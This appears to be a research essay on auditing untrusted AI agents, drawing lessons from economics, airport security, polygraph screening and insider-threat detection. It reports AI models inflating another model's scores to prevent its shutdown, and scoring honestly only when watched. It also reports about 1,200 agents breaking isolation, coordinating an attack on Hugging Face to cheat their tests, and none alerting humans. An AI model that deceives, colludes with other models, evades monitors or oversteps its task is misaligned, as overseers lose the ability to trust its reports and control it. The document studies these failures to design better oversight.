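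Her concern comes from experiments her team reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. In some scenarios, which Kahn (2026) describes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, an imaginary company asked a model to assess another model's work, and an honest assessment would lead the company to shut the other model down. Nobody told the assessor to prevent this, but all eight models in the study acted to protect the other model in at least some runs, for instance by inflating its score.

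Some assessors scored accurately when they thought people were watching and altered the scores when they thought nobody was. Claude Haiku 4.5, made by Anthropic, refused openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. A company can replace a reviewer that openly refuses, but it may never discover a false score.

The assessors were more protective of models that had cooperated with them before, with rates of up to 99%, but they also protected some that had been uncooperative. The eight models came from six companies, so a developer may not avoid the problem by buying its reviewer from a competitor.

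Song does not know why the models did this. They may have been playing a role or imitating patterns in their training data. Safety training may have given them too broad an idea of harm, or they may have had a real preference for keeping other models running. If they were playing a role, they might behave this way less often in routine work, where nothing resembles a story about a threatened colleague.

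Google DeepMind researchers have already found reason to doubt similar results. Earlier cases of models resisting their own shutdown depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal, and the risk fell to almost nothing without that language. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also saw protective behaviour in software that companies use to run agents, although the scenario was still staged.

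Two copies can have goals that sound the same and still be rivals, like two people who both want to be hired for the same single opening. If each copy cares about its own score, a reviewer might gain by exposing the copy it reviews, and a bonus for finding faults, like the one in Tirole's model, could work. The bonus would be less useful if both copies wanted to protect the same model.

### Coordinated action

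In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with a member of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents' activity to a single internal OpenAI model and most or all of the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly. Most of the attackers were therefore copies of one model.

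Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them, so that they could cheat. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task. They also divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR's evidence of coordination is therefore much stronger than similar mistakes would be, although agents sometimes interfered with each other's work.

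About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, but most of these were apparently not active on the message board at the time. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, so at most 53 stayed out.

Some agents may have stayed out only because they were busy with something else, but METR found one that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. When another agent proposed emailing an outsider to get access to data, a different agent objected, and the first dropped the idea. So copies of a model can disagree, and one can sometimes restrain another.

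However, METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. An agent that quietly declines to take part does no harm itself, but it would be useless as a monitor. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that none did would have been about 1 in 170,000. Either each agent's chance was much lower than 1%, or their silence had a common cause.

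The agents' behavior could have several common causes. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to reach a person. Some took their concerns to the other agents instead. OpenAI had not assigned these agents to monitor anyone, so the incident is only weak evidence about how a copy would behave with clear instructions to report and a simple way to do so.

It is also unclear how much it mattered that the agents were copies, because almost all the agents METR looked at had used the message board and so had been in contact as well as being alike. One agent justified continuing partly on the grounds that its "peers" were already attacking. Tens of thousands of other agents do not appear in METR's data, and it is unclear how many would have joined if they had found the board.

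Being similar probably made it easier for the agents to cooperate. METR noticed that they often understood very short messages immediately, and suggests this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The investigators found the same messages hard to interpret without a lot of context.

Copies might also collude without communicating, if each could predict that the other would keep quiet. The Hugging Face attack is not evidence of this, because the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A developer would have to test for it separately, using reviewers that had no contact with the copies whose work they reviewed.

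### When the investigators needed an untrusted monitor

METR had the same shortage of reviewers as any AI developer. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them extremely long. They gave much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR says a similar investigation in that time would have been "completely infeasible" without this help.

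The AI reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change as something harmless, and the reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second AI reviewer about the case, and it replied that the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, which put it even further from the investigators' own view.

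METR saw no specific sign that either reviewer had lied, and its AI reviewers also made errors that helped nobody, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The lenient summaries may therefore have been another shared error. But METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled it, and was not confident it would have noticed.

A developer could investigate why a reviewer is lenient by giving it similar records and changing who appears to have written them. If the reviewer is equally lenient towards a human engineer, it probably accepts explanations too easily. If it is lenient only towards other models, a shared goal becomes more likely.

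### Making a copy less like the author

Defenders of untrusted monitoring can reply that two copies can differ in ways that matter, since the developer can give the reviewer a different role. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had an impossible task and thought they could pass only by cheating. A reviewer with nothing to complete would not have that reason to cheat. But a different role may not be enough, because the models in Song's experiments inflated the scores while acting as assessors.

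The developer can also limit what the reviewer knows. The models in Song's experiments were more protective of a model they had worked well with, and they knew that a bad assessment would lead to a shutdown. The developer could start a new reviewer for each piece of work and not tell it who wrote the work or what will happen after a bad report. This should make it harder for the reviewer to protect a particular colleague, but it might still guess that a copy of itself wrote the work. Keeping reviewers and authors apart can fail too, as OpenAI found when its isolated agents made contact.

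Further training could make the reviewer differ more from the author. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain some of what they did. A developer could leave that training out for reviewers and reward them for finding faults instead. The reviewer might still share the author's blind spots or unintended goals if both came from the same original model.

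Hiding the author's identity and using a reviewer from another company would probably affect shared errors and shared goals differently. Hiding the identity may make a reviewer less protective, but it will not help the reviewer notice a flaw that neither copy understands. A reviewer from another company might notice the flaw and still choose to protect the author.

A company can measure part of the benefit of using a different reviewer by planting the same harmful changes in work for several reviewers, such as an exact copy, a retrained copy and a model from another company. If the exact copy misses many changes that the others catch, the company should not rely on it alone. A good result for the copy would be less informative, because a reviewer that would protect a real author might still report a change it recognised as a test. Researchers have studied countermeasures to collusion between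 models, but have not shown that these work against models stronger than the ones tested.

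## Spending a limited audit budget

A developer that cannot rely on a copy of its model to review everything can still use people and trusted models, but they can examine only a small part of what its agents do. The audit budget is the number of actions they can examine.

Software companies are already short of human reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling code changes per engineer. The company reached the target ten months later. By then, it attributed about 90% of its changes to AI. The load on each reviewer doubled. Automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

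Engineers did not reverse or repair a larger share of changes afterwards, so the lighter scrutiny did no obvious harm. But those figures include only faults that somebody noticed, and a saboteur would try to write faults that are hard to notice.

StrongDM, a software firm, tells its agents that people must not review code, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-generated changes received no review.

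Some actions take longer to audit than others, so it helps to measure the budget in hours, as *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) does. Suppose a company has 40 reviewer hours a week, and its agents use emergency access 20 times and submit 1,000 code changes in that week. Each use of emergency access takes an hour to audit, and each code change takes half an hour. If reviewers audit every use of emergency access, they have 20 hours left, enough for 40 code changes, or 4%. Time spent investigating false alarms also comes out of the 40 hours.

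### When cheating stops paying

Audits can prevent harm even in work that nobody examines, if the chance of an audit puts people off. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in this way in 1968. Let *G* be what someone gains by cheating if nobody catches them, *L* what they lose if somebody does, and *q* the chance that an audit catches them. On average, cheating brings them

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*.

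This is negative, so that cheating does not pay, when

*q* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 90, *q* must exceed 10%. A bank could then, in theory, deter every such theft by auditing only one transfer in nine, or about 11%.

A heavier penalty allows fewer audits. If *L* were 990, *q* would need to be only just over 1%. But heavier penalties also have drawbacks. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) consider a hospital that audits its staff for looking at patients' records without a good reason. Heavy fines might deter snooping, but they could also make staff fearful and less productive. Tirole's model also implies that a worker facing a heavier penalty will pay a supervisor more to hide the evidence.

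The chance of being caught is usually lower than the chance of an audit. If auditors recognise only half the thefts they examine, the bank has to audit more than 20% of transfers to get *q* above 10%. If they recognise one in 20, auditing every transfer would raise *q* to only 5%, and theft would still pay.

A company also has to keep auditing when audits find nothing. Suppose an audit costs $50 and catching a harmful action saves $5,000. If the audits deter everyone, a manager will see months of spending with no result and may cut them, which makes cheating worthwhile again. Economists call this an inspection game. If neither side can commit in advance, cheating tends towards the rate at which an audit breaks even, here $50/$5,000, or 1% of actions. The company would want more audits above that rate and fewer below it.

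The company can do better by committing to a rate just above 10%. Blocki and colleagues assume the auditor commits first and the employee then responds. They also argue that an audit system, like a good cipher, should be effective even if everyone knows how it works. The company can therefore publish its audit rate, as long as nobody can find out which actions it will audit.

### Random and targeted audits

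In a purely random audit, every action has the same chance of selection. A targeted audit gives riskier actions a higher chance, which can save a great deal of work. Suppose that anyone caught loses 90, but that some actions offer a cheat much more than others:

| Type of change | Number per week | Gain from cheating | Audit rate needed | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 1,000 | 1 | 1.1% | 11 |
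| Shared code | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| Payment system | 10 | 90 | 50% | 5 |

About 26 audits a week would be enough if auditors recognise every harmful change they see. If the company used a single rate for everything, that rate would have to be 50%, or 555 audits a week.

But the company has to know what a cheat could gain from each type of change. If a routine edit could give someone control of the payment system, an audit rate of 1.1% would be far too low. A company should therefore keep some of its budget for audits chosen purely at random, which may turn up a kind of harm nobody thought to look for.

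Whatever the rates, the timing should be hard to predict. *Decision Analysis of Polygraph Security Screening* notes that testing employees at known intervals is probably less effective than testing them unexpectedly. A spy who knows that the next polygraph is four years away can act until then without expecting a test.

Police at Los Angeles airport used to run each vehicle checkpoint every other day. This predictable schedule weakened the deterrent, because anyone who drove past an active checkpoint on Monday knew that the road would be clear on Tuesday.

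### The Los Angeles airport checkpoints

In August 2007 the airport police began using a program called ARMOR to choose where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport. They later used it to assign dog patrols to terminals. Pita, Jain and colleagues, in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, describe how it treats the problem as a game between a leader and a follower. The police, as leader, commit to a strategy first, and the attacker, as follower, sees the strategy and responds.

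They use a small example to show why going first can help. The leader chooses A or B, and the follower chooses C or D. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower chooses C | Follower chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader chooses B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader does better with A whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and chooses C, so the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to B, the follower chooses D and the leader gets 3. The leader can do even better by committing to choose between A and B with a coin toss. The follower then expects 0.5 from C and 1 from D, so it chooses D, and the leader gets 3.5 on average.

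ARMOR does the same calculation with many more options. The payoffs depend on how much damage an attacker could do by using each road, how heavy the traffic is and what kinds of attacker the police expect. Suppose the police have two checkpoints for three roads, and roads A and B lead to much more valuable targets than road C. ARMOR might put the checkpoints on A and B 70% of the time, on A and C 15% of the time, and on B and C 15% of the time. Roads A and B would then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and road C would have one 30% of the time. An attacker who watched for months could learn these percentages but would still not know where the checkpoints would be the next day.

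People are bad at choosing randomly, which is one reason to let a computer do it. Officers could still overrule ARMOR when they had specific intelligence, but the program warned them if their changes departed too far from the recommended probabilities.

In one comparison, three dog teams placed by ARMOR scored higher than six assigned to terminals with equal probability. But the score was based on the payoffs that ARMOR was built to maximise, so the result depends on whether those payoffs were right. Police also made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, mostly of people trying to bring weapons into the airport. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment and that the arrests may not have been due to ARMOR's schedule.

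An attacker may gain publicity even from a failed attack. In the deterrence formula, this publicity reduces *L*, the attacker's loss from being caught, so the police need a higher chance of catching the attacker to deter the attack. A developer would find *L* harder to estimate for a model, because the developer knows less about what the model might want than the police know about what an attacker wants.

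### Auditing every village road

According to the formula, more audits should reduce cheating. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, usually about $8,800. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of these projects. Before construction began, 283 randomly chosen villages learned that the agency would definitely audit theirs. The auditors would read out their findings at a public village meeting.

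To measure theft, he sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. His team also checked local prices and asked villagers about their wages, then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Some material disappears even when everyone is honest, so he built four short test roads to find out how much.

In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Olken estimated the fall at eight or nine percentage points in most versions of his analysis, and at about five in one. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the fall, rather than anything the auditors corrected, since villages with an extra audit during construction did no better than those audited only afterwards.

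Still, officials who knew that an audit was coming could not account for almost a fifth of the money. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were usually breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, that did not prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so their chance of being punished was much lower than their 100% chance of being audited.

Olken's results also suggest that audits work better when officials have more to lose. He estimated that audits reduced missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years.

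Some officials may have switched to a kind of corruption that the auditors didn't check. More of their relatives got jobs on the audited projects, although Olken notes that officials may simply have thought relatives would work harder. A company that audits only its agents' code changes could have a similar problem if the agents can also do harm by editing documents or sending messages.

Audits of AI agents may often be as inconclusive as the village audits were. A reviewer who finds that an agent skipped a required test has identified a breach of procedure, but cannot tell from that alone whether the agent was hiding something or hurrying to finish.

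### Changing who pays the auditor

In Gujarat, auditors were the source of the problem. Plants that might cause heavy pollution had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

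Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the readings.
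- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. When engineers repeated the measurements, 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to reassure the regulator but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 44% of true readings exceeded the limit, and auditors falsely reported 29% of all readings as within it, concealing about two-thirds of violations.

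The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year also reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from using more honest auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut it most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

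The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell from the experiment which one mattered most. They argue that each change supported the others. For example, if nobody repeated the readings, a plant could undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe. They found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, but not from a randomised comparison.

An AI company could copy most of this. The team that wants to release an agent should not choose the agent's auditors or pay them by the number of audits they finish. The company should also reserve part of its budget for repeating audits. If it repeats 20% of them, a budget of 120 audits covers 100 first audits and 20 repeats. Giving up 20 first audits is worthwhile if the auditors would otherwise conceal most of what they find, but not if they are already careful and honest. A few months of repeats would show which is the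 case.

### Whether a model has anything to lose

The Indonesian officials and the Gujarat plants changed their behaviour because they had something to lose if they were exposed. A company can retrain a model or take away its access, but either is a loss to the model only if it interferes with something the model is trying to achieve.

If a model loses nothing it cares about when it is caught, *L* is 0 and *G*/(*G* + *L*) is 1. The company would need a *q* above 100%, so no audit rate could deter the model. A small loss lowers the required *q* only slightly. If *G* is 10 and *L* is 1, *q* must still exceed about 91%.

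Redwood Research expects a scheming AI to care a lot about being caught, because it would be in a much worse position once its developer knew it was scheming. For instance, a model that hoped to influence how its developer trained later models would need to keep the developer's trust. *L* might even be larger for such a model than for a human thief, because if one copy were caught, every copy could lose its access.

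That argument depends on the model having aims beyond its current task. A model that cares only about finishing that task has little reason to care what happens afterwards. A model with long-term aims may not care either if its developer is about to replace it, or if one act would achieve everything it wants. With *L* at 90 and *G* at 810, *q* would have to exceed 90% to deter it. Audits are therefore more likely to deter a model with long-term aims from small thefts than from a final act that makes exposure irrelevant.

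There is a little evidence that observation affects some models. In Dawn Song's experiments, some of the models acting as assessors falsified scores only when they thought nobody was watching. This doesn't show that the prospect of consequences deterred them, since they may only have learned in training to behave differently when observed.

A developer could test deterrence more directly by giving a model the same staged task many times and varying whether it is told that reviewers check 1%, 10% or 50% of its work. If the model does less harm at higher rates, audits deter it, whatever the reason. If it stops doing harm at about 10%, it is behaving as though *L* were nine times *G*. A model that does no harm at any rate may have recognised the test, and one that does the same harm at every rate may not have believed the stated rates.

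Until a developer has such evidence, it should plan as if *L* were 0 and treat any deterrence as a bonus. Audits are still useful on that assumption, because reviewers can stop an action if they examine it before it takes effect. If they examine it afterwards, they can tell the company what its model is doing, so the company can repair the damage and change the model or its permissions. Audits have the same benefits with an overeager agent like the one at PocketOS, which probably wasn't weighing its chances of being caught.

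### Repeated harm and single acts

If reviewers audit a random 2% of actions and recognise harm whenever they see it, the chance that they find at least one of *n* harmful acts is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>:

| Harmful acts | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 150 | 95% |

A small random audit is quite likely to expose an agent that does harm repeatedly, but very unlikely to catch one that needs to do it only once. If reviewers recognise only half the harmful acts they examine, the chance of finding at least one of 50 falls to 39%.

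Auditors often have many chances to catch a human insider. The typical fraud in ACFE's collection lasted a year. *Decision Analysis of Polygraph Security Screening* reports that 38% of the American spies caught since 1978 were caught on their first attempt, so most had escaped detection at least once. Spies who were never caught may have acted more often than those who were, or only once.

An agent may give a company less time to catch it than a human employee would. A clerk who makes 50 false payments over a year could face an audit after the third, but an agent might make all 50 in a minute. An audit the next morning would probably find at least one if enough of the payments were checked, but the money would be gone. Reviewers may also fail to recognise harm that an agent spreads over many submissions, as RobotCorp's imagined adversary can, because each piece might look innocent on its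 own.

A company should treat irreversible actions separately. Suppose its agents take 10,000 actions a day, 40 of them irreversible, and its reviewers can check 240. The reviewers could check all 40 irreversible actions before they take effect and use the other 200 audits on a random sample of about 2% of the rest. If they instead chose all 240 at random, each irreversible action would have only a 2.4% chance of being reviewed.

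This stops working if there are more irreversible actions than the reviewers can handle. With 1,000 a day, the company would have to let most of them through unexamined or make the agents wait. It could also make some of these actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted data for 30 days in a place the agents cannot reach. If an audit flagged a deletion a week later, the company could still restore the data.

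## Why searching for rare insiders produces false alarms

An organisation can look for disloyal employees directly, instead of auditing actions, by testing everyone or scanning everyone's computer records for suspicious signs. But nearly all employees are loyal, so most of the people such a search flags will be innocent, even if the test is good.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) uses an imaginary workforce of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies, to illustrate the problem. The base rate, meaning the share of spies in the whole workforce, is therefore 1 in 1,000.

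Everyone takes a polygraph test, which records heart rate and other bodily signals while an examiner asks questions. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 8 of the 10 spies. Its false positive rate is 16%, so it also flags 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees.

| | Spies | Loyal employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Passed | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

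The chance that a flagged employee is a spy is 8/1,606, or 0.5%. That is five times the chance before the test, but 199 out of every 200 flagged people are still innocent.

Bayes' theorem gives the answer for any workforce and any test. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged person is a spy is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Here that is 0.0008/(0.0008 + 0.15984), which is again 0.5%. Many people would guess a much higher figure because they notice the 80% and forget how few spies there were. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

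In a criminal investigation, a much smaller share of the same test's flags are false alarms. If 5,000 of 10,000 suspects are guilty, it flags 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones, so 83% of those it flags are guilty.

### How accurate the polygraph is

The Council's committee focused mainly on agencies such as the Department of Energy, which used polygraphs to screen staff at its laboratories. The committee measured a test's accuracy with an index called A, which is the chance that a randomly chosen spy gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen loyal employee. Guessing gives an A of 0.5, and a perfect test has an A of 1.

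A test can give correct results for almost every employee and still catch no insiders. If 10 of 10,000 employees were insiders, a test that passed everyone would be right 99.9% of the time.

The National Research Council reports that the middle half of the values of the accuracy measure A ran from 0.81 to 0.91 across the studies its committee accepted. The committee thought real accuracy was probably lower. In most of the studies, volunteers such as psychology students lied about a staged crime and had little to lose if the examiner caught them. In real cases, examiners often knew some of the evidence before they began, which could have made the test look better than it was.

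Screening is also harder than investigating a particular crime because its questions are broader. An employee knows whether they took a certain file home yesterday. But if an examiner asks whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, a loyal employee may remember a careless remark to their spouse and react as though they were lying.

### What happens when the threshold is raised

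The false positive index is the number of innocent people a test flags for each spy it flags. *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the Council's report, calculates it for a base rate of 1 in 1,000:

| Share of spies caught | Innocent people flagged per spy, A = 0.90 | Innocent people flagged per spy, A = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 208 | 452 |
| 50% | 70 | 232 |
| 20% | 20 | 104 |

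The workforce example gives 200 rather than 208 because it rounds the false positive rate down to 16%. With an A of 0.80, catching eight spies would require flagging about 3,600 innocent people, more than a third of the workforce.

An agency can flag fewer people by raising the threshold, the score at which someone fails. At a threshold that catches only 20% of spies, a test with an A of 0.90 flags about 40 innocent employees instead of 1,600, but it passes eight of the ten spies.

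Agencies seem to have chosen high thresholds for flagging polygraph results. The National Research Council notes that only 3% of 8,784 counterintelligence polygraphs at the Defense Department produced a significant response or substantive information. Agencies had reason to avoid low thresholds, because the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left some officers effectively suspended for years. The FBI tested about 700 people after it caught Robert Hanssen, an agent who had passed secrets to the Russians, and fewer than 1% had results it could not resolve. The council's committee thought Hanssen would probably have passed such tests, even if he had taken three of them during his 15 years of spying and had not tried to beat them.

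At a high threshold, passing the test is very weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. Before the test, an employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. If the threshold is set so that the test catches 20% of spies, 9,959 people pass and eight of them are spies, or about 1 in 1,245. Yet the committee found that many officials believed anyone who passed was cleared.

The CIA's investigators became less suspicious of Aldrich Ames when he passed a polygraph test. If they had thought there was a 10% chance that he was a spy, his passing this test should have lowered their estimate to about 8%, which is too small a drop to justify pausing an inquiry.

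The committee concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening" at federal agencies. It accepted that the test might still deter spies or prompt confessions, because those effects depend on people believing it works. If an agency uses the test anyway, the committee wanted a failed test to lead only to further investigation, not directly to dismissal.

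The committee also worried about countermeasures. People can deliberately change every bodily signal the polygraph measures, and in some laboratory conditions this has let liars pass. Nobody knew whether it would fool an examiner trained to look for it. But a spy backed by a foreign intelligence service has a strong reason to learn these techniques and someone to teach them, so the test may work worst on the most dangerous people. If countermeasures let four of the eight detected spies pass, the agency would still have 1,598 innocent people to investigate, or about 400 for each spy caught.

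### False alarms in computer security

Software that searches computer records has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson supposes that a small office network produces a million log records and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If the software examines the records in groups of ten, it has 100,000 events to judge, and two of them are intrusions.

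| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real, if the software detects both intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% |

Detecting more intrusions helps much less than reducing false alarms. If software has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and detects only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still real. Axelsson therefore argues that the false alarm rate is the main limit on such software.

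One person could investigate 100 alarms a day if each took a few minutes, but would probably stop taking them seriously after finding nothing in the first 50. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but research in power stations and factories suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also repeats old advice to burglars to break in during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

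### The FBI's attempt to predict insiders

After the Hanssen case, the FBI spent more than a decade improving its search for insiders. For a time, it tried to predict which employees would turn against it. According to Dark Reading's *5 Lessons From The FBI Insider Threat Program* (2013), Patrick Reidy, the bureau's chief information security officer, said the system did worse than chance.

According to Nextgov's *Insider Threats ≠ Hackers* (2013), Reidy later said the early system relied too heavily on the Hanssen case. A system designed around one spy may pick up his personal habits rather than traits spies share. Kate Randal, an FBI analyst, blamed bad science and complained that much of the research on insiders looked only at the guilty.

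When Schneier (2013) repeated the story in *Lessons From the FBI's Insider Threat Program*, some of his readers suggested that the FBI could do the opposite of what the system recommended. That works if the system reliably gives spies lower scores than loyal staff, but not if it just flags the wrong few people. Suppose it flags 100 of 10,000 employees and misses all ten spies. Doing the opposite would mean investigating the other 9,900, of whom 1 in 990 is a spy, hardly different from the 1 in 1,000 among all employees.

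The FBI then began comparing known insiders with employees it assumed were loyal. Randal said that disgruntlement and problems at work distinguished the two groups less well than expected, while stress from a divorce, trouble working in a team and a habit of retaliating distinguished them better. The evidence behind Shaw and Sellers's critical path did not include this kind of comparison.

The bureau also stopped trying to predict which employees would turn against it. Instead, it recorded how much data each employee normally printed, copied or sent, and looked for changes. Reidy recommended collecting at least six months of records before trying to detect anything.

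Reidy reports in *Combating the Insider Threat at the FBI* that average data movement did not distinguish the suspect group from other staff. When the FBI compared people with their own past behaviour, it found a modest difference, with 21% of the suspect group and 12% of everyone else having more than one unusual spike within 90 days.

That difference might be useful to an investigator who already suspects someone, but it would make a very poor screening test. Among 10,000 employees with ten insiders, it would flag about two insiders and 1,200 innocent people, or roughly 570 innocent people for each insider it caught. These figures may overstate how well it would find spies, because the suspect group combined 65 espionage cases with more than 200 employees whose conduct had been less than exemplary.

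Reidy's main advice was to put deterrence before detection. The FBI let employees classify and encrypt their own data, which made them more responsible for it. As they worked, it reminded them that there were rules and the bureau was recording what they did. It also trained careless staff, who caused 24% of incidents but took up 35% of his team's time. Reidy reports that such incidents fell by 7% in a year, though a fall that small might have happened anyway.

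### Narrowing the search

Reidy considered personnel records much more valuable than monitoring software. He said that a security team would waste its own time and employees' time if it investigated everyone whose printing rose on a Friday afternoon. It might find something if it looked only at the ones who had been fired that morning.

The personnel records help by narrowing the search to a group with a higher base rate. Suppose one dismissed employee in 20 takes documents on the way out. Among 1,000 dismissed employees, a test with the 80% sensitivity and 16% false positive rate of the workforce example would flag 40 of the 50 thieves and 152 innocent people. That is about four innocent people for each thief flagged, compared with 200 for each spy when the agency tests everyone. But a search limited to dismissed employees would have missed Ames and Hanssen, who were still trusted when they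 spied.

Doctors often follow a positive screening test with a more accurate one. The National Research Council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph, and no serious research on combining it with other kinds of screening.

A company can also wait for more evidence instead of acting on every signal, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes. Suppose software flags half of all insiders and 1% of loyal employees each week. In the workforce of 10,000, it would flag five insiders and about 100 loyal employees in the first week. If each week's results are independent and the company investigates only people flagged two weeks in a row, it would investigate two or three insiders and one loyal employee.

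False alarms often repeat. An accountant who prints hundreds of pages every Friday may trigger the same false alarm every week. Waiting to see whether an alarm repeats also gives a real insider another week to steal.

A honeypot, such as a fake file that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, should attract fewer innocent people. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models how many honeypots a company should plant and how much evidence it should require before it accuses someone. With a fixed number of honeypots, requiring more evidence reduces false accusations but makes insiders harder to catch. If the company then adjusts the number of honeypots and the length of monitoring to catch the same share of insiders, the reduction in false accusations can disappear. The best amount of evidence depends on how the company weighs the harm an insider might do against the harm of accusing an innocent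 person.

### How common insiders are

All these calculations depend on a base rate that nobody knows. *Decision Analysis of Polygraph Security Screening* suggests estimating it from the 139 Americans in Taylor and Snow's database. An analyst would add the spies the government caught but kept secret and those it never caught, then divide the total by the number of people with access to important secrets.

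Suppose ten million people had such access over the period. The 139 known spies would be about 1 in 72,000 of them. If there were ten times as many spies, the base rate would be about 1 in 7,200. Nobody can check which figure is closer, because undetected spies can't be counted.

The National Research Council estimates that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a test with an accuracy index (A) of 0.90 that caught 80% of spies would flag about 20,800 innocent people for each spy it caught. If there were ten times as many spies, it would still flag about 2,080 innocent people for each one caught.

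Uncertainty about the base rate therefore does little to strengthen the case for mass screening. Even this unusually accurate test would flag at least 100 innocent people per spy unless more than about 1 employee in 500 were a spy. The base rate matters more to an agency deciding how many investigators to hire, since ten undetected spies would justify a much larger team than one.

Minor violations are far more common than espionage, especially if they include secrets that people tell their partners. A search for any breach of the rules would therefore produce fewer false alarms, but most of the people it found would be harmless.

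Undetected spies also make it hard to measure a test's sensitivity. If an agency screens 10,000 people and finds no spies, there may have been none, or the test may have missed them all. Some of the employees the FBI assumed were loyal might have been spies.

### Detection tools in real organisations

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by simulating a workforce in which they know who is guilty. In one such simulation, *OrgForge-IT* (2026), two AI models reached equally good final verdicts on who was an insider, but one had first picked out three people for closer examination and the other 41, so a single score can mislead. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports about 34 false positives per simulated run for one version of its system, and leaves testing on real company records for later.

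Simulated employees are probably too predictable. Many studies use the CERT dataset, a collection of artificial records whose ordinary behaviour was generated by random sampling. Real employees change projects, help other teams and open files out of curiosity, so a tool that rarely raises a false alarm on the CERT data may raise many more in a real company.

Security vendors publish figures from real organisations, but these can be hard to interpret. For example, *Insider Threats: Turning 2025 Intelligence into a 2026 Defense Strategy* (Seals, 2026) reports that the security firm Flashpoint counted 91,321 instances of insider activity in 2025. We can't turn that count into a base rate without knowing how many people Flashpoint was observing, and it doesn't show how many innocent people a detection tool would flag. *ADR* (2026) reports that 49% of the alerts from a working system were false,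 but that system monitors AI agents rather than people.

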